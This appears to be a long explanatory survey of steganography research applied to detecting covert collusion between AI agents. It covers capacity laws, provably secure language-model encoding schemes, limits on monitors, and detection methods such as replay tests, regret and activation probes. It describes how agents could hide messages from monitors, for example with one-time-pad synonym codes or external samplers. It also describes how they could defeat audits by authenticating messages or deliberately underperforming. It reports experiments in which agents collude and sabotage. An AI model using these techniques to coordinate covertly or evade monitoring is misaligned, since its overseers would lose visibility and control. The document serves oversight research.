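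Experiments with images agree closely with the square root law. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested three hiding methods against four detectors, varying the image size and payload size. They treated a single image as a collection of many small covers, so the law should apply to image size. Filler reproduces their result for a method called F5. The largest payload that kept the detector's error rate at 10% grew as image size to the power of 0.53, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root. The exponent was almost the same for an error rate of 25%. At 0.53, an image ten times as large can hide about 3.4 times as much.

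Methods for hiding and detecting messages both improved considerably over the following decade. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), a student project at Oxford, repeated the experiments with newer methods on two large sets of images and found that the law still held. A slightly faster growth rate, √n × log n, may have fit the results even better. Theory predicts this rate for efficient codes, because the sender's choice of which places to change also carries information.

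### What the law assumes

Treating each element as independent of the others is a poor model for pictures and a worse one for sentences. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the square root law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it. The proof assumes that the sender alters each element independently and that the hiding is imperfect. If altered covers follow exactly the same distribution as innocent ones, the law does not apply, and the safe payload can grow in proportion to the amount of text.

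The 2009 proof doesn't cover the output of a language model, where each token can depend on everything written before it. In the 2010 talk, Ker conjectured that the law holds much more widely, as long as the influence of distant elements fades quickly enough. That condition may be roughly true of separate transcripts of a routine job, which hardly influence one another, but it is less convincing within one long conversation.

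The warden in the proofs knows the exact distribution of innocent covers, which no real monitor does. Filler points out that the law still limits a sender whenever the monitor can build a detector that works at all, because the monitor can then pool that detector's results. Better knowledge of the covers makes the safe payload smaller, but the payload still grows at the same rate.

The square-root law also requires the instances to share a long enough key, which tells the receiver which choices carry the payload. Picking 500 choices out of 10,000 at random takes nearly 2,900 bits of shared information, about six times as much as the orders themselves contain. Ker showed that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the law to hold. With a shorter key there are fewer possible patterns of positions, so a monitor with enough computing power could try them all, and the safe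 payload grows even more slowly than the square root. The law may therefore overstate how much two instances can safely send if they share only a brief instruction in their prompts.

### Senders that can consult the detector

A sender's safe payload can grow faster than the square root of the number of objects if the sender knows which objects the detector handles badly. Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2021), in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, found that senders were considerably harder to catch when they used their own detector to decide how much data to hide in each image. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, measured how this affects the growth of the safe payload. They used bags of 16 to 4,096 images and adjusted the payload until the monitor's average error rate was 20%.

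When the sender and the monitor had the same detector and the sender raised the scores of its images as evenly as possible, the safe payload grew as the number of images to the power of 0.79 to 0.85. At 0.85, a hundred times as many images can hide about 50 times as much data, compared with ten times as much under the square root law. The payload grows faster because some images' scores barely change however much data they contain. A larger bag has more of these images, and the sender can find them by trial and error.

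The advantage shrank when the monitor used a different detector from the sender's, even an inferior one. When the sender used an older type of detector and the monitor used a particular neural network, the exponent fell to 0.50. It fell as low as 0.13 when a more aggressive sender completely filled the images that the older detector scored as safest. But the loss was small for some pairs of neural networks, with the exponent staying above 0.80.

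This gives operators of AI agents a reason to keep the agents from querying the monitor's detector or seeing its scores. A monitor built on the same language model as the agents could have a similar weakness without any leak, since the agents might be able to predict which messages it will classify as harmless. Running a second, differently built detector over the same log would take little extra work, but the results from pairs of neural networks suggest that it might not help much if the two detectors make similar mistakes.

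### From images to messages

Ker, Zakaria and colleagues, Wu, and Dworetzky and Fridrich all worked with images. Their error rates do not carry over to text, but we can use the same arithmetic for adding evidence to estimate how much pooling might help a text detector that fails on single messages. Dimgba and Williams's detector had an AUROC of 0.725 on the synonym channel. If the scores follow a bell curve, a payload raises the average score by about 0.85 standard deviations.

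Averaging 25 responses by one sender reduces chance variation to a fifth, so the gap becomes about 4.2 standard deviations. The AUROC would then exceed 0.99, and a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 97% of senders that use the channel in every response. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they may be optimistic because, at the strictest threshold, the real detector caught one of 104 responses with hidden messages, while a bell curve predicts about seven.

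The number of responses the monitor needs also depends heavily on how often the sender uses the channel. If only one response in five has a payload, the average shift is a fifth as large, and the monitor needs about 25 times as many responses, or 625, for the same confidence. A busy agent could produce that many in a day. If an agent hides one bit in every hundredth response, the monitor would need to pool about 250,000.

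## Codes that leave no trace in the text

Cryptographers have proved that some codes leave the distribution of text unchanged. No test of the text alone can detect such a code, however many transcripts are pooled. This applies to word counts and to any future classifier or language-model judge. However, the proofs rely on the sender and receiver meeting requirements that an AI instance that can only write text would struggle to meet.

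### Two definitions of an undetectable code

Cachin calls a code ε-secure if the KL divergence between innocent text and text carrying a hidden message is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. The definition allows for a monitor who knows everything about the method except the key and has unlimited computing power.

Encrypting the payload isn't enough to meet this standard. In one of Cachin's examples, innocent messages are random bit strings with an even number of ones. The sender encrypts a one-bit payload, writes it over the first bit of such a string and sets the last bit to make the number of ones odd. Anyone who counts the ones can tell that the string carries a payload, even without the key needed to read it. The divergence is infinite, because no string can be both innocent text and stegotext.

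Cachin also relies on a standard theorem that processing the text cannot increase the divergence. If the divergence is zero for the full text, it is also zero for any word count, classifier score or summary computed from that text.

Hopper and colleagues define security through a game played by a monitor, called the warden, with realistic computing power. The warden first draws as many innocent messages as it likes. It then submits payloads it chooses to a black box, which either hides them using a secret key or ignores them and returns innocent text of the same length. The warden then guesses which kind of box it has. If it answers "hidden" 51% of the time with the first kind and 50% with the second, its advantage is 0.01. The code is secure if every efficient warden's advantage becomes negligible as the key gets longer. Since the warden may query the box many times, this definition covers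 pooled tests.

Hopper and colleagues proved that such codes exist if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. A monitor that could reliably detect one of these codes from its text would therefore also break the cryptography behind that code.

### How encrypted bits can replace random numbers

Such codes are possible because language model software already uses random numbers to choose words. Suppose a model gives "steady" and "stable" a probability of 0.4 each and "calm" 0.2. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "steady" if it is below 0.4, "stable" if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and "calm" otherwise.

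A payload encrypted with a one-time pad looks like random bits to anyone without the pad. If the sender uses those bits in place of the random number, the three words keep their probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The receiver, who knows the probabilities, can work out from each word which range the number fell in. "Steady" means the number was below 0.4, so its first binary digit must be 0. "Stable" doesn't determine even the first digit, because its range includes numbers on both sides of 0.5. Much of the research on these schemes is about such uneven ranges, which make it hard to recover the payload without distorting the probabilities.

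The sender can stretch a short key into a long stream of pseudorandom numbers. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) proves the security of one such scheme by changing it into ordinary sampling one step at a time. The first change replaces the pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones, and the later changes leave the output distribution exactly the same. Anyone who could tell the scheme's text from the model's ordinary text could therefore tell pseudorandom numbers from random ones, which good cryptography is meant to prevent.

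A text can read naturally without meeting this standard. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) presented a method for hiding one readable text inside another. A language model rated the results about as plausible as real Reddit posts, but usually less probable than the texts they concealed. The method sometimes has to avoid a word that is almost certain. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. The method writes the model's most probable word only when the hidden text requires it, which in one article was about 40% of the time. Over ten such places, ordinary sampling would choose a different word less than once on average, while the method would do so about six times.

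### Which schemes preserve the distribution

Yan and colleagues compare six schemes that researchers describe as provably secure. Only four keep the model's original distribution at every step.

| Scheme | Basic idea | Distribution unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| ADG (2021) | Sort tokens into groups of equal probability | No |
| Meteor (2021) | Encrypt the payload again at each step and sample with it | No |
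| iMEC (2023) | Link payload and text through a joint distribution | Yes |
| Discop (2023) | Let the payload choose among copies of the distribution | Yes |
| SparSamp (2025) | Combine the payload with pseudorandom numbers | Yes |
| RRC (2026) | Adapt range coding, a data-compression method | Yes |

ADG would be exact if the tokens could be divided into perfectly equal groups, but real probabilities rarely allow this. Sources disagree about Meteor, which *Shifting-Merging* (2025) calls perfectly secure. Rounding may explain the difference, since Yan and colleagues describe a later refinement of Meteor-type schemes that reduces the distortion caused by rounding probabilities. A small distortion of this kind might never matter in practice. If rounding moved a 50% choice by one part in 65,536, the divergence would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. (A nat is the unit of divergence with natural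 logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

iMEC is based on a theorem that *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates: a code is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a joint distribution that links two random quantities, here the encrypted payload and the text, without changing how either behaves by itself. The strongest possible link conveys the most information, but finding it exactly is too hard to compute for large vocabularies, so iMEC approximates it. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), which introduces RRC, iMEC also makes some decoding errors and needs a lot of computation.

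Discop is faster but wastes capacity when one token dominates. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) explains that the minimum entropy, which depends only on the most likely token, limits Discop's rate. If one token has a probability of 95% and another 5%, the minimum entropy is 0.07 bits, while the full (Shannon) entropy is 0.29 bits. Such lopsided probabilities are common in an assistant's prose. SparSamp and RRC use nearly all of the available entropy.

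No perfectly secure scheme can carry more hidden information than that entropy, because it can encode bits only in the model's own random choices. The earlier estimate of about 50 bits for a 200-token assistant message therefore applies to these schemes too.

### A ceiling on every detector

Few codes will be perfect in practice, so it is useful to know how much a small divergence helps the monitor. Ghanem gives a simple limit for a monitor that sees only the agents' traces. If D is the divergence in nats between everything the monitor would see from innocent agents and everything it would see from colluding ones, then

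true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(D/2).

Ghanem derives this from a known result called Pinsker's inequality, but a direct proof is short. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the true-positive rate, with b at least as large as a. Replace each log with the monitor's verdict, "flagged" or "not flagged". Because processing cannot increase the divergence, the divergence between the verdicts is at most D:

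a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ D.

The left side is zero when b equals a. As b rises above a, it grows at a rate of (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, that rate is at least 4(b − a). Integrating from a to b shows that the left side is at least 2(b − a)². So 2(b − a)² ≤ D, which rearranges to the limit above.

For a single decision, a divergence of 0.005 nats means a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √0.0025, or 0.05. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate could then catch at most 6% of colluders. A sender stays within this limit if, in one choice, it writes "steady" 55% of the time where an innocent sender would write it 50% of the time.

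The divergences of independent transcripts add up. To limit the monitor to the same gain of 0.05 over 10,000 transcripts, the sender must keep the divergence in each to at most 0.005/10,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. With one such choice per transcript, it could write "steady" at most 50.05% of the time. At 55%, the total divergence would be 50 nats and the formula would give a ceiling of 5, which guarantees the sender nothing because no gain can exceed 1.

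If the monitor has only a random quarter of the messages, and the messages are independent, D falls to a quarter of its original value and the largest possible gain is halved. With a perfect code, D is zero for any number of transcripts, so the monitor flags colluders exactly as often as it flags innocent agents.

### Whether a steady covert rate can stay hidden

Ghanem concludes from this ceiling that there is always some positive covert rate below which detection is infeasible. For imperfect codes, this conflicts with the square root law, under which the share of a log that can safely carry hidden data shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

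In the earlier synonym example, a share β of the sender's choices carry orders, which gives a divergence of about 0.02β² nats per choice. To keep the total over n choices at 0.005 nats, the sender must set β = 0.5/√n. A perfect code could use every choice if the two words are equally likely and the sender encrypts each order with a fresh pad bit.

| Choices in the log | Orders with the imperfect code | Share of choices | Orders with a perfect code |
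|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | 1,000,000 |

If the sender with the imperfect code kept using 0.5% of its choices, its z-score would grow from 0.1 after 10,000 choices to 10 after 100 million.

Ghanem's claim holds for perfect codes. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, proved that such codes can have a positive rate when the elements of the cover are independent and identically distributed. The rates of earlier perfect schemes shrank to zero. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended this kind of result to sources in which each element depends on a limited number of earlier ones. In its scheme, the number of hidden bits per element approaches the entropy of the source, even if all the sender knows about the source is how far back the dependence reaches.

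A weaker form of the claim holds for an imperfect code and a log of fixed size. The sender can choose a rate low enough to keep the monitor's gain below any small number, such as 0.05, but not at exactly zero. The sender loses this protection if the operator keeps adding transcripts.

Ghanem also argues that giving agents tools lowers the threshold rate, because they can spread a payload over more channels. But under Ghanem's definition, tools should raise the threshold, since the agents could send more without being detected. The values in Ghanem's paper are placeholders for future experiments, and nobody has measured the threshold for real agents.

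### What perfect security requires

The sender and receiver need a key. A convention reached through shared training may not be secret enough, because a monitor running the same model might arrive at it too. A random key in both agents' prompts would be safe from an outside monitor, but a company that runs both agents could read it. Hopper and colleagues note that one of their constructions also works with public-key encryption, in which the receiver publishes one key and keeps another private. The agents would then not need to share a secret in advance, but they would have to carry out the encryption.

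A short key can also fail if the sender reuses it carelessly. Suppose A encrypts every order with the same pad bit, and 60% of the orders are "hold". To an observer who doesn't know the bit, any single message is equally likely to start with S or L. But over 1,000 messages, about 600 or about 400 will start with S, depending on the bit. The log as a whole therefore has nonzero divergence, even though each message has zero divergence when judged alone.

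Most schemes also require both sides to know the exact probability of every possible next token. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) states this assumption. The probabilities depend on everything the sender has read and written, including its private prompt and any reasoning that the receiver never sees. Yan and colleagues warn that sharing prompts to keep the two sides synchronised creates another channel that also needs protection.

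Some newer designs need less access to the model. *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* describes a scheme in which only the sender needs the model. In another scheme, described by Yan and colleagues, the sender hides a payload by choosing among several candidate outputs. The sender still has to obtain those candidates, but doesn't need to see any probabilities. Hopper and colleagues similarly assume that the sender can draw independent samples of innocent text and return to an earlier point to draw again. They call this assumption the weakest point of all their constructions.

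Matching a distribution exactly hides a message only if innocent text has that same distribution. Cachin points out that a message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) argues that KL divergence alone misses much of what makes language natural. This objection is weaker when a monitor compares one model's text with another's, because innocent agents use the same kind of sampling. But an instance with instructions to collude may choose different topics or arguments. A perfect code would preserve the distribution of text the instance writes under those instructions, and that distribution could still differ from an innocent instance's.

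The sender must also control the sampler. In the published schemes, the sender is a person or program that runs the model and decides which token to write. An AI agent can change the token probabilities through what it reads and writes, but it cannot choose the random numbers, which its operator's software draws.

Finally, the receiver has to reconstruct the sender's calculation exactly. Messages usually travel as plain text, and the receiver's software may split the same words into different tokens. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) notes that perfect security must then hold for the visible text, whose entropy also limits the payload. The SyncPool method removes the resulting decoding errors without changing the distribution, but Yan and colleagues report that its capacity drops to zero if it must use the entire vocabulary. They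 also cite evidence that hosted models can produce different probabilities for the same prompt on different runs. Such mismatches mostly garble the payload without making it easier to detect. Error-correcting codes can compensate for some of them, but they lower the rate.

Hopper and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover unusual message lengths, because it compares stegotext with innocent text of the same length. This matters in practice. Yan and colleagues observe that current implementations usually stop writing as soon as they have hidden the whole payload, sometimes abruptly. A monitor could therefore pool message lengths and endings even if the words revealed nothing.

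### What an instance could manage by writing alone

An instance that only writes text could not run a scheme like Discop or RRC as published. It would have to know its own token probabilities precisely, encrypt the payload without a program and make the operator's sampler follow the result. It might be able to use the much simpler one-time-pad code described earlier, with "steady" and "stable" in place of S and L and the list of random bits in both agents' prompts. The receiver needs only the list and the convention, so differences in tokenization or computation hardly matter.

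This code is perfect only if the two words are equally likely. Cachin analyses the general case, in which a sender divides the possible messages into two groups of roughly equal probability and uses a random key bit to decide which group stands for 0. Suppose innocent instances write "steady" 55% of the time, while A's encrypted orders produce it 50% of the time. The divergence is again about 0.005 nats per choice. A monitor that knows the innocent rate and allows 1% false positives would catch A 95% of the time after about 1,600 choices. The square root law therefore applies again to an instance that misjudges its normal word frequencies by five percentage points.

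The operator could also check A's token probabilities, which the text doesn't show. Once A has consulted the list, its next word is nearly certain, whereas an innocent instance could still choose either word. Rerunning A's full prompt ten times would therefore produce the same word nearly every time. An innocent instance with two equally likely words would produce the same word all ten times in only about one in 500 such tests. An outside monitor without A's prompt could not run this check.

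An agent that can run programs comes closer to meeting the conditions. It could encrypt its payload exactly and write the message with an open-weight model whose sampler it fully controls. The text would then follow that model's distribution, so it would escape a pooled test only if innocent agents wrote the same way. The operator could also see in the log that the agent called a program to write a message it could have written itself.

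## Looking beyond the text: the receiver's actions and the models' activations

A hidden message is only useful to colluding agents if it changes what the receiver does. Even a perfect code, which leaves the distribution of text unchanged, must therefore affect the receiver's behaviour, and a monitor that can observe the receiver's actions can look for that effect. A monitor with access to the models can also examine their internal computations.

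### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues compare the receiver with an outsider, a model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. An auditor picks a task with known correct answers and a way to score them. Both models attempt the task with the message and without it. The message's usefulness to a model is the improvement in that model's score, and the steganographic gap is the difference between the two improvements:

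gap = (receiver's score with the message − receiver's score without it) − (outsider's score with the message − outsider's score without it).

Suppose the task is to guess whether seller A wants seller B to hold its price. B and the outsider are each right half the time without A's message, but with it B is right 95% of the time and the outsider 55%. The message therefore raises B's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the outsider's by 5, a gap of 40 points. Dividing this gap by B's 45 points gives the normalised gap, about 0.89, which is the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can use.

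The gap depends on how much a payload matters to the task, regardless of its length. A single bit that settles the decision produces a large gap, and a long payload irrelevant to the task produces none. By contrast, small payloads are the hardest to find with word statistics.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips, reasoning in writing before answering. One version reasoned in plain words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each version was both sender and receiver, because it wrote the reasoning and then used it to answer. One of the other versions acted as the outsider.

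| Receiver's code | Codewords the outsider knows | Receiver's gain in accuracy | Outsider's gain in accuracy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Sun and Moon | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

(The approximate values follow from the other numbers in their rows.) When the outsider was an identical copy of the receiver, the gap was about zero, as expected. In the bottom two rows, the outsider was missing two codewords each time, yet the gap was 0.70 in one and 0.29 in the other. An outsider that already knows "Sun" and "Moon" can probably guess much of the rest from context. The number of codewords an outsider lacks is therefore a poor guide to how private a code is, and an auditor has to measure what the outsider can extract.

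### How good the outsider has to be

In these measurements, the outsider had to answer at once. Anwar and colleagues then let it reason about the text first, adding the word "Wait" to its notes to keep it going up to a set length. With more reasoning about the Sun-and-Moon code, the gap shrank and the outsider more often worked out explicitly which word meant heads. Measuring the gap against an outsider that has to answer at once can therefore make a simple code look more private than it is.

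The size of the gap also depends on which model is used as the outsider. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. One explanation they offer is that models from the same family share tendencies that help them decode each other's text. If so, a copy of the colluding model is a poor choice of outsider, because it may be able to read part of the code without having learned it.

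A weak outsider can also distort the gap. It may fail to follow an open message, which looks the same as a hidden payload. Or it may gain more from the message than the receiver does, because it starts from a lower score, and this makes the gap negative. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable ones, hidden signalling is a more likely explanation than a difference in skill.

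In the loan experiment, the outsider can read the code. A model summarised loan applications and then decided each case from its summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was accepted. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to predict about 90% of the decisions, while the legitimate rule, that income should exceed expenses, predicts only 70%.

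The tone of the summaries carried information, but the untrained version of the model could use it equally well. With the summary, both versions predicted 88% of the loan decisions. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the untrained version had a lower score without the summary and so gained twice as much from it. When the task was to guess the applicant's nationality, neither version gained anything, and the gap was zero. By this definition, the summaries used a public code, not steganography. The applicants' nationality still decided their loans, so messages can be harmful even without a positive gap.

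### What the gap requires

The auditor must be able to intercept a message, replay it to different models, and observe their responses without real consequences, for example in a simulated market. The message also has to affect the task during the test. If a receiver stores a hidden instruction and acts on it a month later, the effect won't show up in the gap.

The auditor also has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues encoded solutions to mathematical problems with a cipher that substituted letters but left digits unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to find the answer, because the numbers were still readable, but large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested, which the cipher had scrambled. They suggest using a set of tasks based on the harms an auditor is most worried about.

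A receiver that suspects it is being tested could shrink the gap by deliberately doing badly. Ignoring the message altogether would look odd, so the receiver would have to guess the outsider's score and match it. The auditor can make this harder by keeping the outsider's identity secret or using several outsiders.

In all of these experiments, one model read its own reasoning. The definition also covers two agents that exchange messages, but Anwar and colleagues did not test that case.

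### Replaying a message to the partner and an outsider

Denamganaï tested two separate agents and did without an artificial task by looking at the receiver's own decisions. If a code lies in the wording of A's messages, rewording a message should change what B does, but should make no difference to an agent that doesn't know the code. The test uses logged prompts and works as follows:

1. The operator selects logged hours in which B received a message from A before setting its price. Denamganaï used 40 of the 90 suitable hours in each condition.
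2. Another language model rewords A's message but keeps its meaning. "Steady demand again today" might become "Demand has held up today", which starts with neither S nor L.
3. The operator creates an outsider, a fresh instance of B's model with B's role and the public history of the market, but without B's private instructions, memory and notes.
4. B and the outsider each give five replies to the original message, another five to the same message, and five to the reworded one.
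5. The operator sorts the replies into four actions (lower the price, hold it, raise it or withdraw the offer) and computes the total variation distance between the replies to the original and those to the reworded message. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each action.
6. The operator subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to the original message, which reflects only chance, and averages the results over all hours. The final score is B's average minus the outsider's.

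Suppose B holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but holds once and lowers four times after the rewording. The distance is 0.8. If the two sets of replies to the original message differ by 0.2, B's net reaction is 0.6. An outsider that takes the message as a remark about demand should have a net reaction of about zero.

Denamganaï ran the test in five kinds of simulated market, with ten markets of each kind. In the last kind, A used the first-letter code and also stated a plan in plain words. The plan agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others. For comparison, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 read either A's messages alone or every seller's messages and judged whether there was collusion in the market.

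| Market | Partner's reaction minus outsider's (95% interval) | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, plan stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, first-letter code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
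| Code and stated plan, hours in which they agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated plan, hours in which they conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | same ten markets | same ten markets |

The replay test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but neither message monitor did. The monitor that read only A's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. It could not have told the coded markets from those with only a shared bonus, because a script wrote A's messages with the same distribution in both. The monitor that read everything flagged nine of the ten innocent markets, where sellers talked openly about minimum prices, and flagged the fewest markets when the pair used the letter code alone. It never identified A and B as the colluding pair.

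In an earlier run, the rewording changed B's actions by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000. When A stated a plan openly, the outsider reacted slightly to what A said, but rewording the plan changed B's actions no more than the outsider's, so open collusion doesn't set off the test.

This test also pools data, but it pools changes in behaviour instead of word counts. That should help against codes whose meaning keeps changing, such as the one-time-pad code, which a count over many hours cannot detect. The replay compares B's reactions within a single hour and measures the size of the difference regardless of its direction, so differences from many hours add up instead of cancelling out. Denamganaï did not test such a code, so this is only a prediction.

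### Where the replay test falls short

The evidence comes from one model, DeepSeek v4-flash, in one kind of market. B's instructions stated the code, and a script wrote A's messages. The experiment therefore shows that the test can detect a partner that follows a code, but not that it would detect a code two agents devised themselves.

The test cannot detect a meaning channel, because a faithful rewording keeps the topic and B's reaction stays the same. A rewording that mistakenly changes the meaning could cause a false positive, because B's reaction could change even if there is no code. Denamganaï checked the rewordings, but with the same language model that had written them. Colluders that expect the test could also mark their messages as authentic and ignore any that lack the mark.

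Another weakness is that an operator who can replay B's prompt can also read it. In these markets, B mentioned the code in its notes in all 40 sampled hours of the first experiment, so a search of the logs would have found it. The test would be more useful if B's prompt did not reveal the code, for example because the model had learned a convention in training. But then a fresh instance of the same model might also know the convention and react as B does. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider model from another developer, which would have the same public history but not the same training.

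The replays for four of the six rows in the table took 7,360 replies, which is a manageable but not trivial amount of computation. An operator with thousands of agents would probably run the test only on pairs that a less computationally demanding method had already flagged.

### Measuring the damage to the group

Neither the steganographic gap nor the replay test finds agents that collude because of shared incentives and say nothing about it. A monitor can catch some of these cases by measuring the outcome. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents joint tasks such as dividing up software tickets or arranging patient transfers between hospitals. Every combination of choices has a known total score, so an auditor can calculate how much a coalition of two or more agents lowers the group's total score.

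The measure, called regret, is the score under normal operation minus the score when the coalition makes its own choices and everyone else's choices stay at a fixed baseline. Suppose five agents normally score 100 points. Two of them arrange to take the easy tickets, and the score falls to 85 with the other three agents' choices unchanged. The regret is 15, and the auditor counts it as collusion if it exceeds a threshold set in advance. Fixing the other agents' choices keeps their mistakes from adding to the coalition's regret.

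Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model judge the agents' conversations, and the two measures often disagreed. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often made harmless choices, which they call "collusion on paper". Other agents did damage that their conversations gave little sign of. A monitor that uses only messages or only actions will misjudge some of these groups.

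They also gave pairs of agents a private chat without telling them to collude. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to pursue their own aims at the group's expense. This suggests that agents may use a side channel if they have one. It isn't evidence that they can hide one in ordinary text, because the chat was separate and they could write plainly in it.

Regret has its own limits. The auditor needs a clear joint objective and a record of what normal operation achieves, and real organisations often have neither. Poor coordination can also produce a low score. Some hidden messages do the group no harm. If an agent leaks one bit about a customer's debts to an outside party, every ticket may still go to the right agent.

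### Reading the models' activations

Each layer of a language model produces lists of numbers called activations as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to recognise states such as deception. They hope that an agent taking part in a secret plan will process its task differently, even if its messages look the same as those of other agents.

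*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called NARCBench to test this idea. In each of the 50 training scenarios, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusion runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and can first agree on tactics in private. Rose and colleagues trained the probes on the 36 scenarios in which both agents carried out the plan.

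The probe finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is its position along that direction. Rose and colleagues then combined the agents' activations in five ways, because a monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding:

- Peak suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception split takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two.
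- The asymmetry probe trains a classifier on the variance, range and mean of the scores, together with the deception split.
- Sorted concatenation puts the agents' full activations in order of their scores and trains a classifier on the result.
- Activation alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

If the scores are 3, 2, 0 and −1, the peak is 3 and the split is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. The peak works best when one colluder stands out, and the split works best when two colluders score moderately high. The same choice between the maximum and the mean arises in image detection, where again no rule is best in every case.

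Rose and colleagues tested the probes in two new settings without retraining them. One contains six kinds of sabotage, including slipping faulty code past reviewers, promoting a stock and slanting a news story. The other is a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and uses casual table talk to tell a partner when to bet high. Each pair invents its own code in private before play. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

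| Model | Committees (familiar) | Sabotage (new) | Blackjack signals (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00–1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best results are impressive, especially for blackjack, where the colluders actually hid messages in ordinary conversation. But an operator would have to choose a method before knowing which would work. Activation alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS in both new settings but the worst for Qwen on sabotage, where it did slightly worse than guessing.

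The probes also perform worse when false alarms have to be rare. On the sabotage tasks with Llama, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the blackjack game, activation alignment caught every colluding group without a false alarm, but the test included only 20 honest games. A method with a true false-positive rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 20 honest games.

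### Comparing probes with readers of the text

Rose and colleagues also gave the blackjack conversations to language-model judges. Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 colluding games, and three when told about the threat of card counting. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when given only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. With examples from the committee task, which had also been used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 and raised no false alarms. With examples of card counting that used other codes, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms.

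These conversations therefore contained enough evidence for a capable reader that knew what to look for. The probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of card counting. Bet sizes may also have made the signalling easier to detect than it would be in a real hidden channel. Honest players had instructions to bet between $15 and $75, but in the three codes that Rose and colleagues print, the partner bets nothing when the cards are unfavourable and $150 to $250 when they are favourable.

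In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) provide stronger evidence that text alone can be insufficient for detecting collusion. They ran 2,500 committee discussions based on the NARCBench scenarios, using the model Qwen3-14B. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. Their classifier, which was given the option each member had publicly supported in each round, caught 5% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-positive rate, while their best activation probe caught 86%.

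### A secret instruction or a decision to collude

That probe may be detecting the colluders' instructions rather than collusion itself. In NARCBench, every colluder has a secret instruction that the honest agents lack, so a probe could reach a perfect score by recognising the instruction, whether or not the agent follows it. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording of the scenarios and giving all agents the same final prompt, but the colluders had still read the instruction.

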